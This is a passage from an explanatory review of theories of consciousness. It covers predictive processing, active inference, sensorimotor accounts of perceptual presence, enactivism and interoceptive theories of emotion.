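Theorists need a further proposal to connect this mathematics to experience. The best-known one, which the philosopher Jakob Hohwy and Anil Seth have both developed, is that people consciously perceive whatever their brain's model currently predicts as the best account of its input. On this view, someone whose model gives a 0.9 probability that a tomato is solid sees a solid tomato, rather than one that is 90 per cent solid.

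Predictive processing explains much about the content of experience. The inside of a hollow mask looks like a face that sticks out, even to people who know better, because faces nearly always stick out and the brain's model weights that expectation heavily. In the Kanizsa illusion, people see the edges of a triangle where the page is blank. Predictive processing may also explain why objects seem to have backs, if the model predicts what a viewer would see by moving around them.

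Another proposal is that conscious perception consists in updating the model. Hohwy once wrote that where there is no prediction error to explain away, "there is nothing to be aware of". Marvan and Havlík object that someone can look steadily at a familiar book and keep seeing it while receiving little new evidence about its colour or shape. The hollow mask and the triangle are also problems for this proposal, since the experience of the mask resists updating and the triangle's edges appear without any supporting signal from the page. The best-guess proposal can accommodate all three cases, because a guess can stay the same and can be wrong.

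Experiments also show that people often detect expected objects sooner than unexpected ones, although at least one study found the opposite. As Marvan and Havlík argue, though, the brain might use predictions to clean up and speed up a signal before some other process makes it conscious. Prediction would then be a precondition of the experience without being what makes the signal conscious.

### The minimal theory of Whyte and colleagues

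Hohwy and Seth helped develop the minimal theory, as did Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who devised active inference. Whyte and colleagues reviewed computer models of particular phenomena, including emotion, mind-wandering and failures to notice things, and looked for assumptions the models shared, rather than starting with a definition of consciousness.

One of the models simulates binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different picture and the viewer's perception alternates between them. The simulated viewer can attend to only one picture at a time, and its uncertainty about the other grows until it expects to learn more by switching attention than by continuing to attend to the same picture. What the viewer sees therefore changes because it selects a different policy, without any muscle movement.

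The theory that Whyte and colleagues draw from these models has three core commitments:

1. Organisms minimise variational free energy when they perceive, and expected free energy when they choose policies. This holds for unconscious behaviour as well as conscious behaviour.
2. The contents of consciousness correspond to posterior beliefs about the state of the world, the body or the brain. Contents can't change unless some such belief changes, but a belief can change without any change in experience.
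3. A posterior belief is conscious when it is slow and precise enough to be able to guide the choice of a policy.

The third commitment depends on a distinction between low and higher levels of the brain's model. Low levels represent continuous quantities, such as brightness and speed, and can drive reflexes directly. Higher levels represent distinct alternatives, such as "tomato" and "picture". Choosing a policy requires distinct alternatives because the organism has to compare what would happen under different actions. Whyte and colleagues place consciousness at the boundary between these levels, where the brain turns fast-changing continuous estimates into a form it can use to make such a choice. For this, a belief has to change slowly enough to outlast momentary changes in sensory input and be precise enough to clearly favour one alternative.

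The belief doesn't have to guide anything. Someone gazing idly at a tomato is conscious of it because the belief could inform a choice. Whyte and colleagues regard this capacity as necessary and sufficient for a content to be conscious in humans and in animals with similar brains. They take no position on very different systems.

They arrived at this criterion by reviewing models in which the beliefs that best match the contents of consciousness are those that drive the choice between reports such as "I saw it" and "I didn't". In 2021 Whyte and Ryan Smith built a two-level model in which the first level identified a brief stimulus and the second, slower level chose a report. They varied the strength of the simulated stimulus and the attention it received. Reports of seeing the stimulus rose abruptly and coincided with strong activity at the second level resembling the P3b, a late electrical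 response recorded from the scalp. The model also predicted that a correct expectation would make the P3b smaller when people attended to a clearly visible stimulus, and an independent experiment confirmed this.

But a brain response linked to reporting need not be linked to experience. When people see something without having to report it, the P3b disappears and activity at the front of the brain falls. A second model, from 2022, treats holding information in memory for a later report as a mental action that the simulated viewer can choose whether to perform. When the viewer didn't need to report, second-level activity fell and the P3b-like response vanished, as in people. The second-level belief still remained strong enough that the model would have reported the stimulus almost every time if it had needed to. An experiment that combined scalp recordings with brain scans also found weak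 frontal activity and no P3b when people saw a stimulus irrelevant to their task.

The model succeeds in separating the brain activity that accompanies a report from the activity that makes a report possible. However, it classifies unreported stimuli as seen or unseen by calculating how often the simulated viewer would have reported them. The criterion therefore still measures access, and Whyte and colleagues link it to "the mechanism(s) of conscious access". Someone who thinks people experience more than they can access would want a separate argument that a state's capacity to guide a choice is also what makes it feel like something.

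Whyte and colleagues describe the first two commitments as in some sense logical consequences of active inference, and the third as an inference to the best explanation of the models. That seems too strong for the second commitment, because the equations have no term for experience. Even if F is lowest when "solid" has a probability of 0.9, concluding that the viewer experiences something solid requires a further assumption. That assumption may be a good one, but it has to be justified by what it explains.

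The theory, whose slogan is "To See is to Look", where looking includes shifts of attention, makes several testable predictions. A stimulus to which a person gives high precision when choosing where to look should become conscious sooner than an identical stimulus elsewhere, and a collaboration among rival theorists is testing active inference in this area. In rivalry, if one of the two pictures is fainter but brings a reward, the reward should make it dominate for longer than usual, and making it fainter still should gradually cancel this advantage. Whyte and colleagues accept that their theory would be seriously undermined if attention did not trade reward against information in this way. It would also fail if its models of conscious and unconscious perception became indistinguishable.

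### Prediction without consciousness

The main objection to treating predictive processing as a theory of consciousness is that most of the brain's predicting seems to be unconscious. *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals* (2013) notes that researchers have used predictive coding to explain even spinal reflexes, and that people can make near-optimal inferences from stimuli they process unconsciously. Another common example is mismatch negativity, a brain response to a sound that breaks a pattern, which occurs even in sleep.

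Marvan and Havlík describe people with congenital amusia, a lifelong difficulty in perceiving music. Those who are "beat-deaf" don't notice missing or irregular beats, but their brains usually produce a normal early mismatch response. In other people with amusia, the brain responds to pitch changes as small as an eighth of a tone. If the mismatch response is a sign of updating, updating isn't enough for consciousness. This doesn't yet show that the minimal theory is wrong, because its supporters can reply that the mismatch never becomes stable or precise enough to guide a choice.

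In *Consciousness in the predictive mind* (2014), Hohwy accepts that it is easy to conceive of a system that minimises prediction error and experiences nothing. If minimising error were enough for consciousness, and if all living things do it, then even the simplest organisms would be conscious, which Hohwy doesn't believe. Hohwy suggests that consciousness must depend on minimising error in a particular way or to a particular degree, and that action may determine which of the brain's representations become conscious. Hohwy also recommends the more modest project of assuming that a creature is conscious and then using prediction to explain the structure and content of its experience.

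In *Predictive processing as a systematic basis for identifying the neural correlates of consciousness*, Hohwy and Seth (2020) recommend using predictive processing to guide the search for these correlates. Suppose scientists find that a certain brain region is active whenever people consciously see a striped pattern. From this finding alone, they can't predict what would happen with a different pattern or explain why seeing stripes feels the way it does. If the activity corresponds to a prediction with a certain precision, they can work out when it should occur again and how the experience should change if the precision falls. Hohwy and Seth think the framework can do this because it isn't itself a theory of consciousness, and so doesn't prejudge the answer.

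Psychologists use theories of memory in much the same way, to explain what people remember about their childhoods without explaining why remembering feels like anything. This may be enough to explain the structure of experience, but a theory of consciousness also has to distinguish conscious predictions from unconscious ones. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) still treated this distinction as deciding whether predictive processing can be a theory *of* consciousness as well as a theory *for* the science of it.

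### What could make a prediction conscious?

The minimal theory links action to conscious content through policy selection. An organism that can't act on two incompatible beliefs at once has to settle on one, which would explain why we see either a face or a vase in an ambiguous drawing and not a blend. Policy selection also distinguishes choosing from reflex action without requiring us to know beforehand which of the two is conscious.

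The exact boundary is harder to justify. A person's belief about their own address is stable, precise and able to guide a choice, but they aren't conscious of it all day. Whyte and colleagues can exclude it because they hold that the deepest levels of the model change too slowly to match perceptual experience. Choosing requires a belief to be slow, but the limit on how slow it can be seems to come from observing how quickly experience changes, which is what we wanted to explain. Whyte and colleagues also say that the threshold varies with the task, so it may be hard to tell in advance which side of it a belief will fall on. This matters for the driver deep in conversation who brakes for a car without noticing its colour. The driver could have used the colour to make a choice, so it may be conscious on the minimal theory, but it isn't on O'Regan and Noë's account.

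Temporal depth, or how far a model reaches beyond the present moment, offers another way to draw the line. Whyte and colleagues test its role by simulating sleep experiments in which people hear short groups of tones. Some tones differ from their neighbours, and some whole groups break a pattern built up over many groups. The sleeping brain still responds to the odd tone, but the P3b response to the odd group disappears. When Whyte and colleagues reduced the precision of the slower level's predictions about what follows what, their model lost the P3b but kept the response to the odd tone.

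This fits the idea that fast predictions can continue without consciousness while slow ones cannot. But the late response is missing throughout sleep, including the rapid-eye-movement stage in which people often report vivid dreams, so its loss can't be what makes a sleeper unconscious. Whyte and colleagues recognise this, and suggest that in dreamless sleep a different chemical change cuts the slow level off from the fast one, whereas in vivid dreams the levels stay connected but the predictions become loose and the events bizarre. This explanation is plausible, but it relies more on the connection between levels than on temporal depth. Temporal depth alone doesn't seem to be enough for consciousness, since a weather-forecasting program makes predictions days ahead and hardly anyone would call it conscious for that reason.

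Other theorists appeal to a model of the self. Deane argues that a conscious system predicts what its actions will bring about and also estimates, over periods from moments to years, how reliably those actions bring about what it needs. This "subjective valuation", as Deane calls it, would explain why experience comes from a point of view and why things go well or badly for the one who has it. Both are closely tied to the regulation of the body. One objection is that people on psychedelic drugs sometimes report losing all sense of self while remaining fully conscious. Deane replies that the drugs disrupt the elaborate layers of the self-model but leave some valuation in place.

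*A beautiful loop* (Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria, 2025) proposes three conditions for consciousness: a model of the world, inferences that compete to enter that model, and "epistemic depth", in which the system feeds the finished model back into itself so that, in a sense, it knows it has the model. A brain that only predicts the next sound could lack this loop, so requiring it keeps many unconscious predictions from counting as conscious.

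Of these proposals, the self-model comes closest to explaining why there should be a subject at all, while policy selection most clearly explains why one content becomes available and another doesn't. Each proposal identifies a real difference between kinds of prediction, but none follows from minimising free energy, since unconscious processes do that too. A sceptic can also ask whether the extra estimate or loop in each proposal might run without experience. Vilas, Auksztulewicz and Melloni (2021), in *Active Inference as a Computational Framework for Consciousness*, concluded that such proposals still needed refinement before they amounted to a theory of the processes behind consciousness. The minimal theory has since supplied some of the detail, particularly about report.

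### Acting first and experiencing afterwards

The cognitive scientist Paul Verschure makes action just as central but reverses the order of events. His theory, distributed adaptive control, grew partly out of work with robots. It describes the brain as layers of control built on top of the body, from simple reflexes to learned responses and long-range plans. Many of these processes run unconsciously at once, each with its own predictions, and they deal with the world in real time. Consciousness, in this theory, is a slower process that comes later, puts the results into a single sequence, and reconstructs what happened and why. The brain then uses this reconstruction to adjust the goals and values that will guide the unconscious processes next time.

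Suppose a cyclist swerves to miss a pedestrian who steps into the road. On Verschure's account, unconscious control turns the handlebars, and the conscious experience of seeing the pedestrian and swerving is part of working out what went wrong, which may lead the cyclist to slow down there in future. Working out what happened is especially useful when other people are involved, because the cyclist can only infer their intentions. *The Morphospace of Consciousness* (2023) accordingly presents consciousness as a solution to the problem of pursuing goals in a world full of other agents. To pursue goals in such a world, an agent has to work out the how, why, what, where, when and who of events, which the paper calls the H5W problem.

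The objection from unconscious prediction has less force against this theory, because Verschure expects nearly all the prediction involved in controlling action to be unconscious. In the theory, consciousness serves to learn from action as a whole. But it is no clearer why reconstructing an event should feel like something than why choosing a policy should. The theory also needs to explain cases in which an experience seems to guide the action in progress, as when a cook watches a sauce thicken and turns down the heat at the right moment. Verschure can answer that the conscious scene lags slightly behind and that values learned earlier guide the action.

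Whyte and colleagues, like Verschure, allow fast, reflex-like actions such as the swerve to proceed unconsciously, so the swerve doesn't favour either theory. The theories differ over slower choices such as the cook's. On the minimal theory, the belief that the sauce is thick enough is conscious because it can inform the choice the cook is about to make, whereas for Verschure it is mainly useful for cooking the next sauce. The cook can describe the experience only after turning down the heat, so it is hard to settle this by asking.

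## Why do we experience whole objects when we see only one side?

Someone looking at a tomato on a table receives light only from the side facing them, yet the tomato looks whole, with a back. Noë calls this the puzzle of perceptual presence. Noë (2006), in *Experience of the world in time*, rules out the easy answers that the viewer somehow sees the back or that they judge or infer that it is there. The viewer plainly doesn't see the back. Judgment doesn't explain the experience either, because a person may be certain that a closed purse contains money without the purse looking as if it does, whereas the tomato does look as if it has a back. Noë wants an account of "the perceptual presence of that which is not perceived".

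Noë argues that a viewer experiences the back of a tomato as present because they have access to it. They have a practical, wordless understanding that leaning to one side would bring more of it into view, and that the view would also change if the tomato turned. They need no inner picture of the back. They feel as if they can almost see it and know how to bring it into view. This feeling can be mistaken, since a tomato hollowed out from behind would look just as whole from the front.

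But money in a purse is also accessible through movement, because one can open the purse. Noë therefore has to distinguish between kinds of access. A slight movement of the head immediately changes how the tomato looks, in a familiar way, but does not reveal the money. This difference seems to be one of degree. Noë has since extended the idea of presence to the space behind one's head and beyond the walls of the room, which makes it harder to distinguish perceiving something from merely knowing it is there.

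The philosopher Andy Clark raised a different difficulty, using the example of a soprano who holds a high note for so long that it starts to sound as if it has been going on for a long time. The earlier part of the note is over, and no movement will bring it back. Noë agrees, but denies that the earlier part seems present in the way the back of a tomato does. He says the listener hears the current sound as continuing something, and has access to the singer, who is still holding the note. This describes the experience well, but it means that hearing an event requires understanding how events unfold as well as knowing what movement would reveal.

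### Unnoticed detail

The same puzzle arises for things in plain view. The scene outside a window seems dense with detail, but Noë remarks, in a passage quoted in Leddington's *Perceptual Presence*, that it doesn't seem as if one sees all of it at once and in sharp focus. As with the tomato, Noë's solution is that the detail seems present because one only has to look to find it.

Noë supports this with change blindness, the failure to notice large changes in a scene. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) showed people a picture alternating with an altered version of it for up to a minute, with a brief blank between the two. People found even large, expected changes extremely hard to notice. To test whether the blank had wiped out the first picture, the same researchers left the changing object uncovered and splashed a few small shapes elsewhere on the picture, like mud on a windscreen.

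In the version O'Regan, Rensink and Clark (1996) described in *"Mud splashes" render picture changes invisible*, a prominent object changed colour or position, or appeared or disappeared, every 6.2 seconds. Six "mudsplashes", ovals or squares about a tenth as wide as the picture, appeared with each change, and viewers pressed a button as soon as they saw what was changing. A sudden change normally draws attention to its location, but here the splashes competed for attention. *Change Blindness as a Result of 'Mudsplashes'* (O'Regan, Rensink and Clark, 1999) reported that people could miss large changes even though nothing had covered them. According to a summary in the trade magazine Ophthalmology Management, *Have you ever wondered about stories of cars colliding*, viewers usually noticed changes to the most interesting things the first time they happened, but noticed changes to marginal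 things only the second time or later.

O'Regan and Noë take such results to show that the brain doesn't need to store a detailed copy of the scene, because the world serves as its own representation, which the viewer can consult by looking. When a viewer doesn't notice a car in the picture change from red to blue, Noë concludes that in some sense the viewer never experienced its colour, although they saw no blank patch where the car stood.

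This doesn't follow from the experiment. To notice the change, a viewer has to see the red, remember it, compare it with the blue and recognise the difference. Someone who vividly experienced the red and then the blue but never compared them would also fail to press the button. In further flicker experiments, Rensink and colleagues found support for the idea that early visual representations are volatile, which suggests that the brain may represent a good deal of detail and quickly lose it. As Rensink describes the research, observers fail to report the change, and blindness is an interpretation of that failure. Change blindness is good evidence against a lasting, complete inner picture that viewers can check at will. But it doesn't show how much they experience from moment to moment, so Noë's account of detail has to rest mainly on how well it describes what looking at a scene is like.

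### Seth's synthesis

O'Regan and Noë did not specify what mastery consists of in the brain. Seth (2014), in *A predictive processing theory of sensorimotor contingencies*, proposes that mastery is part of the brain's generative model. This model predicts the current sensory signal and also makes counterfactual predictions about what the viewer would sense if they took actions they may never take.

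Friston and colleagues had already used predictions of this kind to explain eye movements, such as a glance towards a flutter in the corner of one's eye, which the brain selects for its expected information gain. Seth proposes that the more of these predictions the brain's model contains for an object, the more real the object seems. The model contains many for a real pipe, because one can turn it over, look into the bowl and walk round it. It contains fewer for the pipe in René Magritte's painting *The Treachery of Images*, because no way of inspecting the canvas will reveal the pipe's far side, and so the pipe looks like a picture. Seth's theory is about expected action, and he explicitly denies that action itself is necessary for presence. The viewer doesn't have to act on any of these predictions, or even want to.

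Seth applies the idea to synaesthesia, in which one experience regularly triggers another. For example, someone may see a black letter A as black and also see red. Synaesthesia had long been a problem for the sensorimotor theory, because the red has little to do with how the appearance of printed letters changes when people move. The psychologist Jeffrey Gray pointed to people who see green when they hear the word "red". The green is presumably unhelpful when someone warns them about a red bus, so if experience depends on mastering useful contingencies, it ought to disappear with practice.

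On Seth's account, the colour persists because the middle levels of the brain's model have learned to predict it with unusually high precision, so contrary signals from the eyes can't correct the prediction. But the brain makes hardly any counterfactual predictions about the colour. When music makes a person see colours, for instance, shutting or moving their eyes doesn't change them. The person experiences the colour vividly without ever taking it to belong to the world. Seth also uses this to explain a difference among synaesthetes. "Projectors" see the colour at a particular place outside the body, often on the letter itself, while "associators" experience it nowhere in particular. The brain has even less to predict about looking towards or away from a colour with no location, and associators tend to describe their colours as less vivid.

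### Smells, skies and video games

Richness needs a definition before anyone can test the theory. It can't just be the number of actions for which the model makes a prediction, because a person can look at a clear sky in countless directions, and the model can predict the result each time, namely more blue. The predicted results must also differ from one another. By that standard, some experiences fit Seth's original proposal and others don't:

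| Experience | Predictions about one's own actions | Seems real? |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato on a table | Rich | Yes |
| Synaesthetic colour | Poor | No |
| Afterimage of a bright light | Poor | No |
| Vivid dream | Rich, according to Seth | Yes |
| Smell of the sea | Poor | Yes |
| Clear blue sky | Poor | Yes |
| Car in a racing game | Rich | No |

Smells are probably the most damaging case. In *Perceptual presence without counterfactual richness*, Madary (2014) used the senses other than vision as counterexamples, and few people would say that the smell of the sea seems unreal. The racing game comes from *Perceptual presence*, Wanja Wiese's commentary on Seth, which argues that players can control what happens on the screen in many ways but still experience the cars as merely virtual. This example is weaker because a real car would probably support even richer predictions, as Wiese admits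 about a real tomato compared with a virtual one.

Dreams fit the theory only if the dreaming brain makes rich predictions. Seth infers that it does, because dreams reuse material from waking life. He also distinguishes seeming real from being believed real, since lucid dreamers can know that they are dreaming while the scene still looks like part of a world. Wiese suggests a harder test, using dreams in which people report having no body and being only a point in space. These dreamers should make fewer predictions about bodily action, but the objects in their dreams need not seem any less real. Seth agrees that investigating such cases would be fascinating but expects it to be extremely difficult.

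In *The worldly constituents of perceptual presence*, Di Paolo (2014) objects to one of Seth's examples. An ellipse drawn by itself looks like an ellipse, but as the top of a drawn cylinder it also looks like a circle seen at an angle. Seth attributes this change to richer predictions. But both drawings lie equally flat on the page and seem equally real. In this case, richer predictions have changed what the viewer sees but not how present it seems.

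Di Paolo's main objection is that a rich predictive model inside the head can't be enough for presence. Someone walking on a hillside tends to drift downhill, even while climbing, whether or not they can detect it, so what could happen at each step depends on both the walker and the hill. Di Paolo suggests defining presence as sensitivity to these real possibilities, and points out that an agent interacting with its surroundings behaves very differently from one that receives a recording of the same inputs. The suggestion explains why a predictive model needs ongoing interaction with the world to remain accurate. But a dreamed hillside can seem present although there is no slope, so the world's contribution may lie in what the brain has learned from it, which Seth can readily accept.

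Hohwy offered a different replacement for richness. According to Wiese, he proposed that presence depends on causal depth, which is how far the model goes beyond the changing signals to represent features that stay the same across viewpoints. The signals from a tomato change when the wind moves it or it falls from the plant, but a deep model attributes them all to one lasting object. Wiese replies that the thought that one plus one equals two is as independent of viewpoint as anything could be, yet has no perceptual presence. Hohwy could restrict the proposal to perception, and Wiese concedes that it may not make sense to ask how present a thought is. Even then, the sky is a problem for depth as well as richness, because modelling a uniform expanse of blue doesn't require many layers of hidden causes.

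Seth responded by dividing presence in two. Objects such as tomatoes have a "world-revealing" presence, which depends on both depth and expected richness. Seth thinks depth and richness support each other, because a model of a lasting object lets the brain predict the results of many movements, and those movements help it learn about the object. The sky and the smell of the sea lack this kind of presence because we don't perceive them as objects, but they don't seem unreal. On the revised account, things seem unreal when the brain fails to separate causes in the world from causes that depend on the perceiver. Looking around a clear sky violates no predictions, but an afterimage does because it moves with the eyes instead of staying in place like a stain on a wall.

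The revision is an improvement because an afterimage always moves with the eyes. Its sensorimotor contingency is therefore perfectly regular, and a lack of regularity alone can't explain why it doesn't seem real. The same explanation would also fit colours that remain when a listener shuts their eyes. However, Seth's original theory had the advantage of using a single scale, from poor to rich, to predict how real any experience would seem. The revised theory relies on depth, richness and violated predictions, and nobody has measured these separately from the experiences they are meant to explain.

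In *Exploring the link between synesthesia and lucid dreaming through perceptual presence*, Matsuda (2026) starts from Seth's framework but treats synaesthesia as unusually rich in counterfactual predictions, on the grounds that it adds sensations to ordinary perception. In a survey of 616 students, those who reported seeing colours or shapes in response to sounds, tastes or emotions, or experiencing numbers and dates as laid out in space, also tended to report more control over their dreams. Matsuda interprets this as a sign of excessive richness and heightened presence, the opposite of Seth's view. The survey can't settle who is right. Its questionnaires measured neither richness nor the presence of the colours, and 68 per cent of the students reported at least one of the four main kinds of synaesthesia-like experience, far more than the roughly one per cent of people who have the well-studied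 letter-colour kind. Still, Seth and Matsuda use the same theory to reach opposite conclusions about how rich synaesthesia is, so the theory needs a better definition of richness.

Seth has suggested training people to associate letters with colours while varying how the colours respond to the participants' movements. That would test presence more directly than *Sensorimotor predictions shape reported conscious visual experience*, which concerns whether sensorimotor predictions affect what people report seeing when an object breaks into awareness.

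### Looking solid and being present

The philosopher Dan Cavedon-Taylor challenged Noë's explanation of the tomato's solidity by imagining the tomato on a turntable. A viewer who sits still expects to see its far side come round. This expectation is about how the tomato would look if it moved, not if the viewer did. Even when viewers walk round the tomato, they seem to grasp its shape, and walking is just one way of revealing that shape. If so, things can look three-dimensional without viewers having expectations about their own movement.

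Wilkinson (2019), in *Distinguishing volumetric content from perceptual presence within a predictive processing framework*, accepts the point about solidity but not about presence. Expectations about how an object would look if it turned make it look solid, while expectations about what would happen if the viewer moved make it seem present, in the same world as the viewer. A rotating tomato on a screensaver looks solid but not present, because viewers expect to find the back of a monitor if they walk behind it. A flat, realistic cut-out of a tomato on a table can seem present without looking solid. People may learn about the shapes of things by handling them and walking round them, but Wilkinson argues that the resulting expectations are about the things themselves.

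This division makes better sense of the screensaver than richness does. It can also account for the sky, if what matters is whether the relevant expectations hold, however few there are. Noë could consistently accept much of it, because his description of our access to the tomato's back includes movements of the object as well as the viewer. But he used that access to explain why the tomato looks whole, and on Wilkinson's account the viewer's movements are not essential to its looking whole.

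Wilkinson supports the division with research on virtual reality. In one experiment, people wearing a headset stood at the edge of a virtual drop, and their hearts raced more when the display closely followed their head movements. In another, making the drop look more realistic did not increase the effect. According to Wilkinson, a crude scene that responds to turns of the head also gives a much stronger sense of presence than a highly detailed one explored with a joystick, and seeing a virtual arm move with one's own strengthens that sense further. In a film watched through 3D glasses, by contrast, a dinosaur's head seems to jut out of the screen while the viewer sits still, because each eye receives a slightly different image, but the effect weakens if the viewer leans over to see the head from the side.

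These findings are good evidence that a match between movement and sensation helps to produce presence, but they don't show that expectations about movement are part of what presence is. In virtual reality research, "presence" usually means a feeling of being in a place, and a racing heart may reflect fear more than how real the floor looks. The 3D film is also slightly awkward for Wilkinson, since viewers feel an urge to reach out and touch the dinosaur before they have moved. Wilkinson replies that the images arouse expectations about movement, which hold until the viewer tests them. This reply is consistent with the theory, but a theorist who thinks depth signals from the two eyes are enough to produce a brief sense of presence could also say that it lasts until the viewer tests it.

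### What expected action adds

Seth and Wilkinson both start from expectations about what one would sense, whereas Nave, Deane and colleagues (2022), in *Expecting some Action*, focus more on what one could achieve. They deny that minimising expected free energy is enough for experience, just as Hohwy denied that minimising prediction error is enough. They propose that experience depends on being poised over an "action space", which means knowing directly from one's situation which options it offers for pursuing one's goals.

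An action space is much coarser than a set of sensorimotor contingencies. There are countless ways of moving an arm to open a fridge, but for a hungry person they amount to a single option. Nave and colleagues use this coarseness to explain the level of detail at which people experience the world. The early visual system detects tiny oriented edges, and the brain can also represent the abstract category of object, but people see cups, handles and surfaces, because they can reach for or avoid these. Applied to the tomato, this would mean that people experience its back more as a place where the fingers can close than as a collection of unseen views.

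The level of detail also changes with a person's needs and skills. As lunchtime approaches, the soup in the fridge stands out more. Nave and colleagues cite a study in which playing action video games improved people's ability to see faint contrasts. They also note that people can miss something large and stable, such as a person in a gorilla suit, while attending to something else. The viewers could have acted on the gorilla, so the ability to act can't alone determine what people see. Nave and colleagues add that an object must also be worth acting on, and they trace this value to the body's need to stay within safe limits.

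One difficulty is that people see a great deal that they can't use. Someone lying on the grass can enjoy slight differences of shade in a cloud they will never touch. Nave and colleagues extend the action space to mental actions, which could include shifting attention from one part of the cloud to another. But if the action space includes everything a person can attend to, the proposal no longer explains much about why people experience these details and not others.

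Nave and colleagues suggest that this readiness for intentional action accounts for much of what perception is like. They ask whether it also explains consciousness itself and answer "Probably not". They describe their account as a blueprint for a being that would report a world of opportunities and act as though it cared about them. People who accept the hard problem will want to know why such a being would experience anything, whereas philosophers who reject it may think that explaining the being's reports and behaviour mostly explains consciousness.

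## Does the work of staying alive explain feeling and the sense of self?

According to Nave and colleagues, soup appeals to a hungry person because the body needs to stay within safe limits. The enactive approach starts from the same need. A living thing dies unless it keeps rebuilding itself, and enactivists argue that this gives even a single cell a point of view, which a stone lacks. Some neuroscientists similarly propose that emotions arise as the brain predicts and controls the state of the body.

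### From a cell to a point of view

Varela and the biologist Humberto Maturana coined the word "autopoiesis", or self-production, for the organisation of a living cell. A cell's chemical reactions make the molecules they need, including those that form the membrane holding them together. The network of reactions therefore keeps producing itself and marking itself off from its surroundings. A crystal growing in a salt solution also forms by itself and lasts, but it doesn't remake the processes that formed it.

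Autonomy extends this idea beyond chemistry. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* explains that Varela considered a system autonomous if its processes form a closed network, in which each process depends on others and helps to make others possible, and if that network forms a recognisable unit. *We can work it out* gives metabolic, immune, neural and sensorimotor processes as examples. A closed network can still exchange matter and energy with its surroundings, as a cell does when it takes in food and gives off heat. Enactivists add that such a network is precarious, because each process would run down if the others stopped supporting it.

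Autopoiesis is all or nothing, since the network either sustains itself or doesn't. It therefore can't explain why one situation is better than another for an organism that would survive both. According to *An enactive account of placebo effects*, this is why enactivists now emphasise adaptivity. Adaptivity is an organism's capacity to regulate itself and its relationship to its surroundings so as to move away from the limits of what it can survive. For example, an adaptive animal looks for shade long before it is in danger of heatstroke.

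Sense-making is behaviour that responds to what things mean for the organism's survival. The standard example is a bacterium in water with more sugar on one side. The bacterium swims in short, straight runs and tumbles between them to change direction. It tumbles less often while the sugar concentration is rising, so it drifts towards the source. Sugar is food only for organisms that can live on it, although its chemical structure does not depend on them.

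In *Mind in Life* (2007), Thompson uses these ideas to argue that "where there is life there is mind". Bogotá, in *Where There is Life There is Mind… And Free Energy Minimisation?*, describes the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A living thing is an autonomous system that produces itself and marks itself off from its surroundings.
2. Its existence is precarious, so it has to keep its own processes going.
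3. To do this, it regulates its exchanges with its surroundings before it reaches the limits of what it can survive.
4. Some encounters therefore help it to continue and others threaten it, which makes them good or bad for the organism itself.
5. By responding to these differences, the organism makes sense of its surroundings, which have a meaning from its perspective that they would otherwise lack.
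6. Sense-making is the basic form of cognition, so living things have minds.

One might object to the fourth step that oil is good for a lawnmower. Enactivists can reply that a lawnmower works well or badly only by its owner's standards, whereas a bacterium's own activity determines what it needs. This is a real difference, but it may give the bacterium only a very limited perspective. *Zoom Out Camera! The Reflexive Character of an Enactive Account* criticises enactivists for returning so often to the example of a lone cell with a single glucose sensor. It warns against confusing the one distinction the cell draws, between itself and everything else, with the distinctions an observer draws between a cell, a liquid and a source of sugar.

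*Knowing Groundlessness* goes further, moving from having a perspective to having feelings in two sentences. It first argues that an autonomous organism has norms of its own, then concludes that some interactions are "experienced as good" and others as bad. Nothing in the six steps justifies the word "experienced". Someone could accept all of them and still think that a bacterium swims towards sugar without feeling anything.

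Thompson goes further than the six steps. According to Bogotá, Thompson considers the continuity between life and mind "deep", meaning that some structures of human experience are also found in life itself. A person cares about staying alive and looks ahead to what they need, and a bacterium's activity is likewise directed at its own survival. The comparison helps explain why human experience is so full of need and concern. But two things can share a structure and still differ in other properties, so the common structure doesn't establish that the bacterium experiences anything.

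### Predicting the body from within

Interoception is the sensing of the body from inside, including the heartbeat, breathing, hunger and temperature. Seth and Friston (2016), in *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, treat it as a form of active inference. According to the theory of active inference, a person lifts an arm because the brain predicts the signals that the muscles would send if the arm were rising, and reflexes in the spinal cord then move the arm until the signals match. Seth and Friston propose that the brain controls the inner organs in the same way. For example, it predicts a certain blood pressure, and reflexes adjust the heart and blood vessels until the pressure matches the prediction. On this view, regulating the body is a kind of action.

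When a person's blood sugar falls, precise signals from the body can trigger a reflex that releases stored glucose. The brain can instead give those signals less weight, which holds off the reflex while the person cooks and eats a meal. Which happens depends on how confident the brain is in its longer-range expectations about what the person will do.

Seth and Friston also distinguish actions that gather information from actions that control something. People move their eyes largely to find things out, but it would be dangerous to let blood pressure rise too high just to learn whether it would come down again. The brain's model of the inner body therefore serves control more than accurate description. Seth and Friston leave open how this affects what bodily feelings are like. It may explain why fear, unlike a tomato, doesn't seem to have a shape or a hidden side, because a model built for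 control needs to track whether things are going well or badly more than what they look like.

In the nineteenth century, William James and Carl Lange argued that an emotion is the perception of a change in one's own body. Later theories added that people interpret the change, so a pounding heart can be part of fear before an exam but just a sign of effort on a treadmill. Seth and Friston build on both ideas, proposing that the content of an emotion depends on the brain's beliefs, at many levels, about what is causing the body's signals. Sel (2014), in *Predictive codes of interoception, emotion, and the self*, notes that here too the brain can reduce prediction error either by revising its model or by acting. A nervous student might realise that her pounding heart comes from running up the stairs, or might calm it by breathing slowly.

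*Emotion Beyond Bias* warns against a looser version of the theory, in which emotions are simply prediction errors. In the proper version, emotions are the states the brain infers to explain its signals. In *Book review*, a review of Seth's *Being You*, Lundh (2026) objects that if people experience only the brain's best guesses, the theory leaves out the surprise, confusion and uncertainty they feel while the brain is still forming a guess. Seth could reply that the brain also guesses about its own state, and that surprise is one of these guesses. But this stretches the idea of a best guess, which was originally about the causes of sensory signals.

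In 2016, Seth and Friston acknowledged that direct evidence for or against interoceptive predictions was still lacking. They argued instead from anatomy and an analogy with vision. In the brain areas that control the inner organs, the layer of cells that receives incoming signals elsewhere in the cortex is poorly formed, which might suit these areas to sending predictions. Seth and Friston suggested using detailed brain scans to check whether signals descending from these areas carry predictions, and whether emotions depend more on the predictions than on prediction errors. They left open what makes some of these predictions conscious, but speculated that the conscious ones might be those at the highest levels, which can guide many different responses.

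### Feeling as the basic form of consciousness

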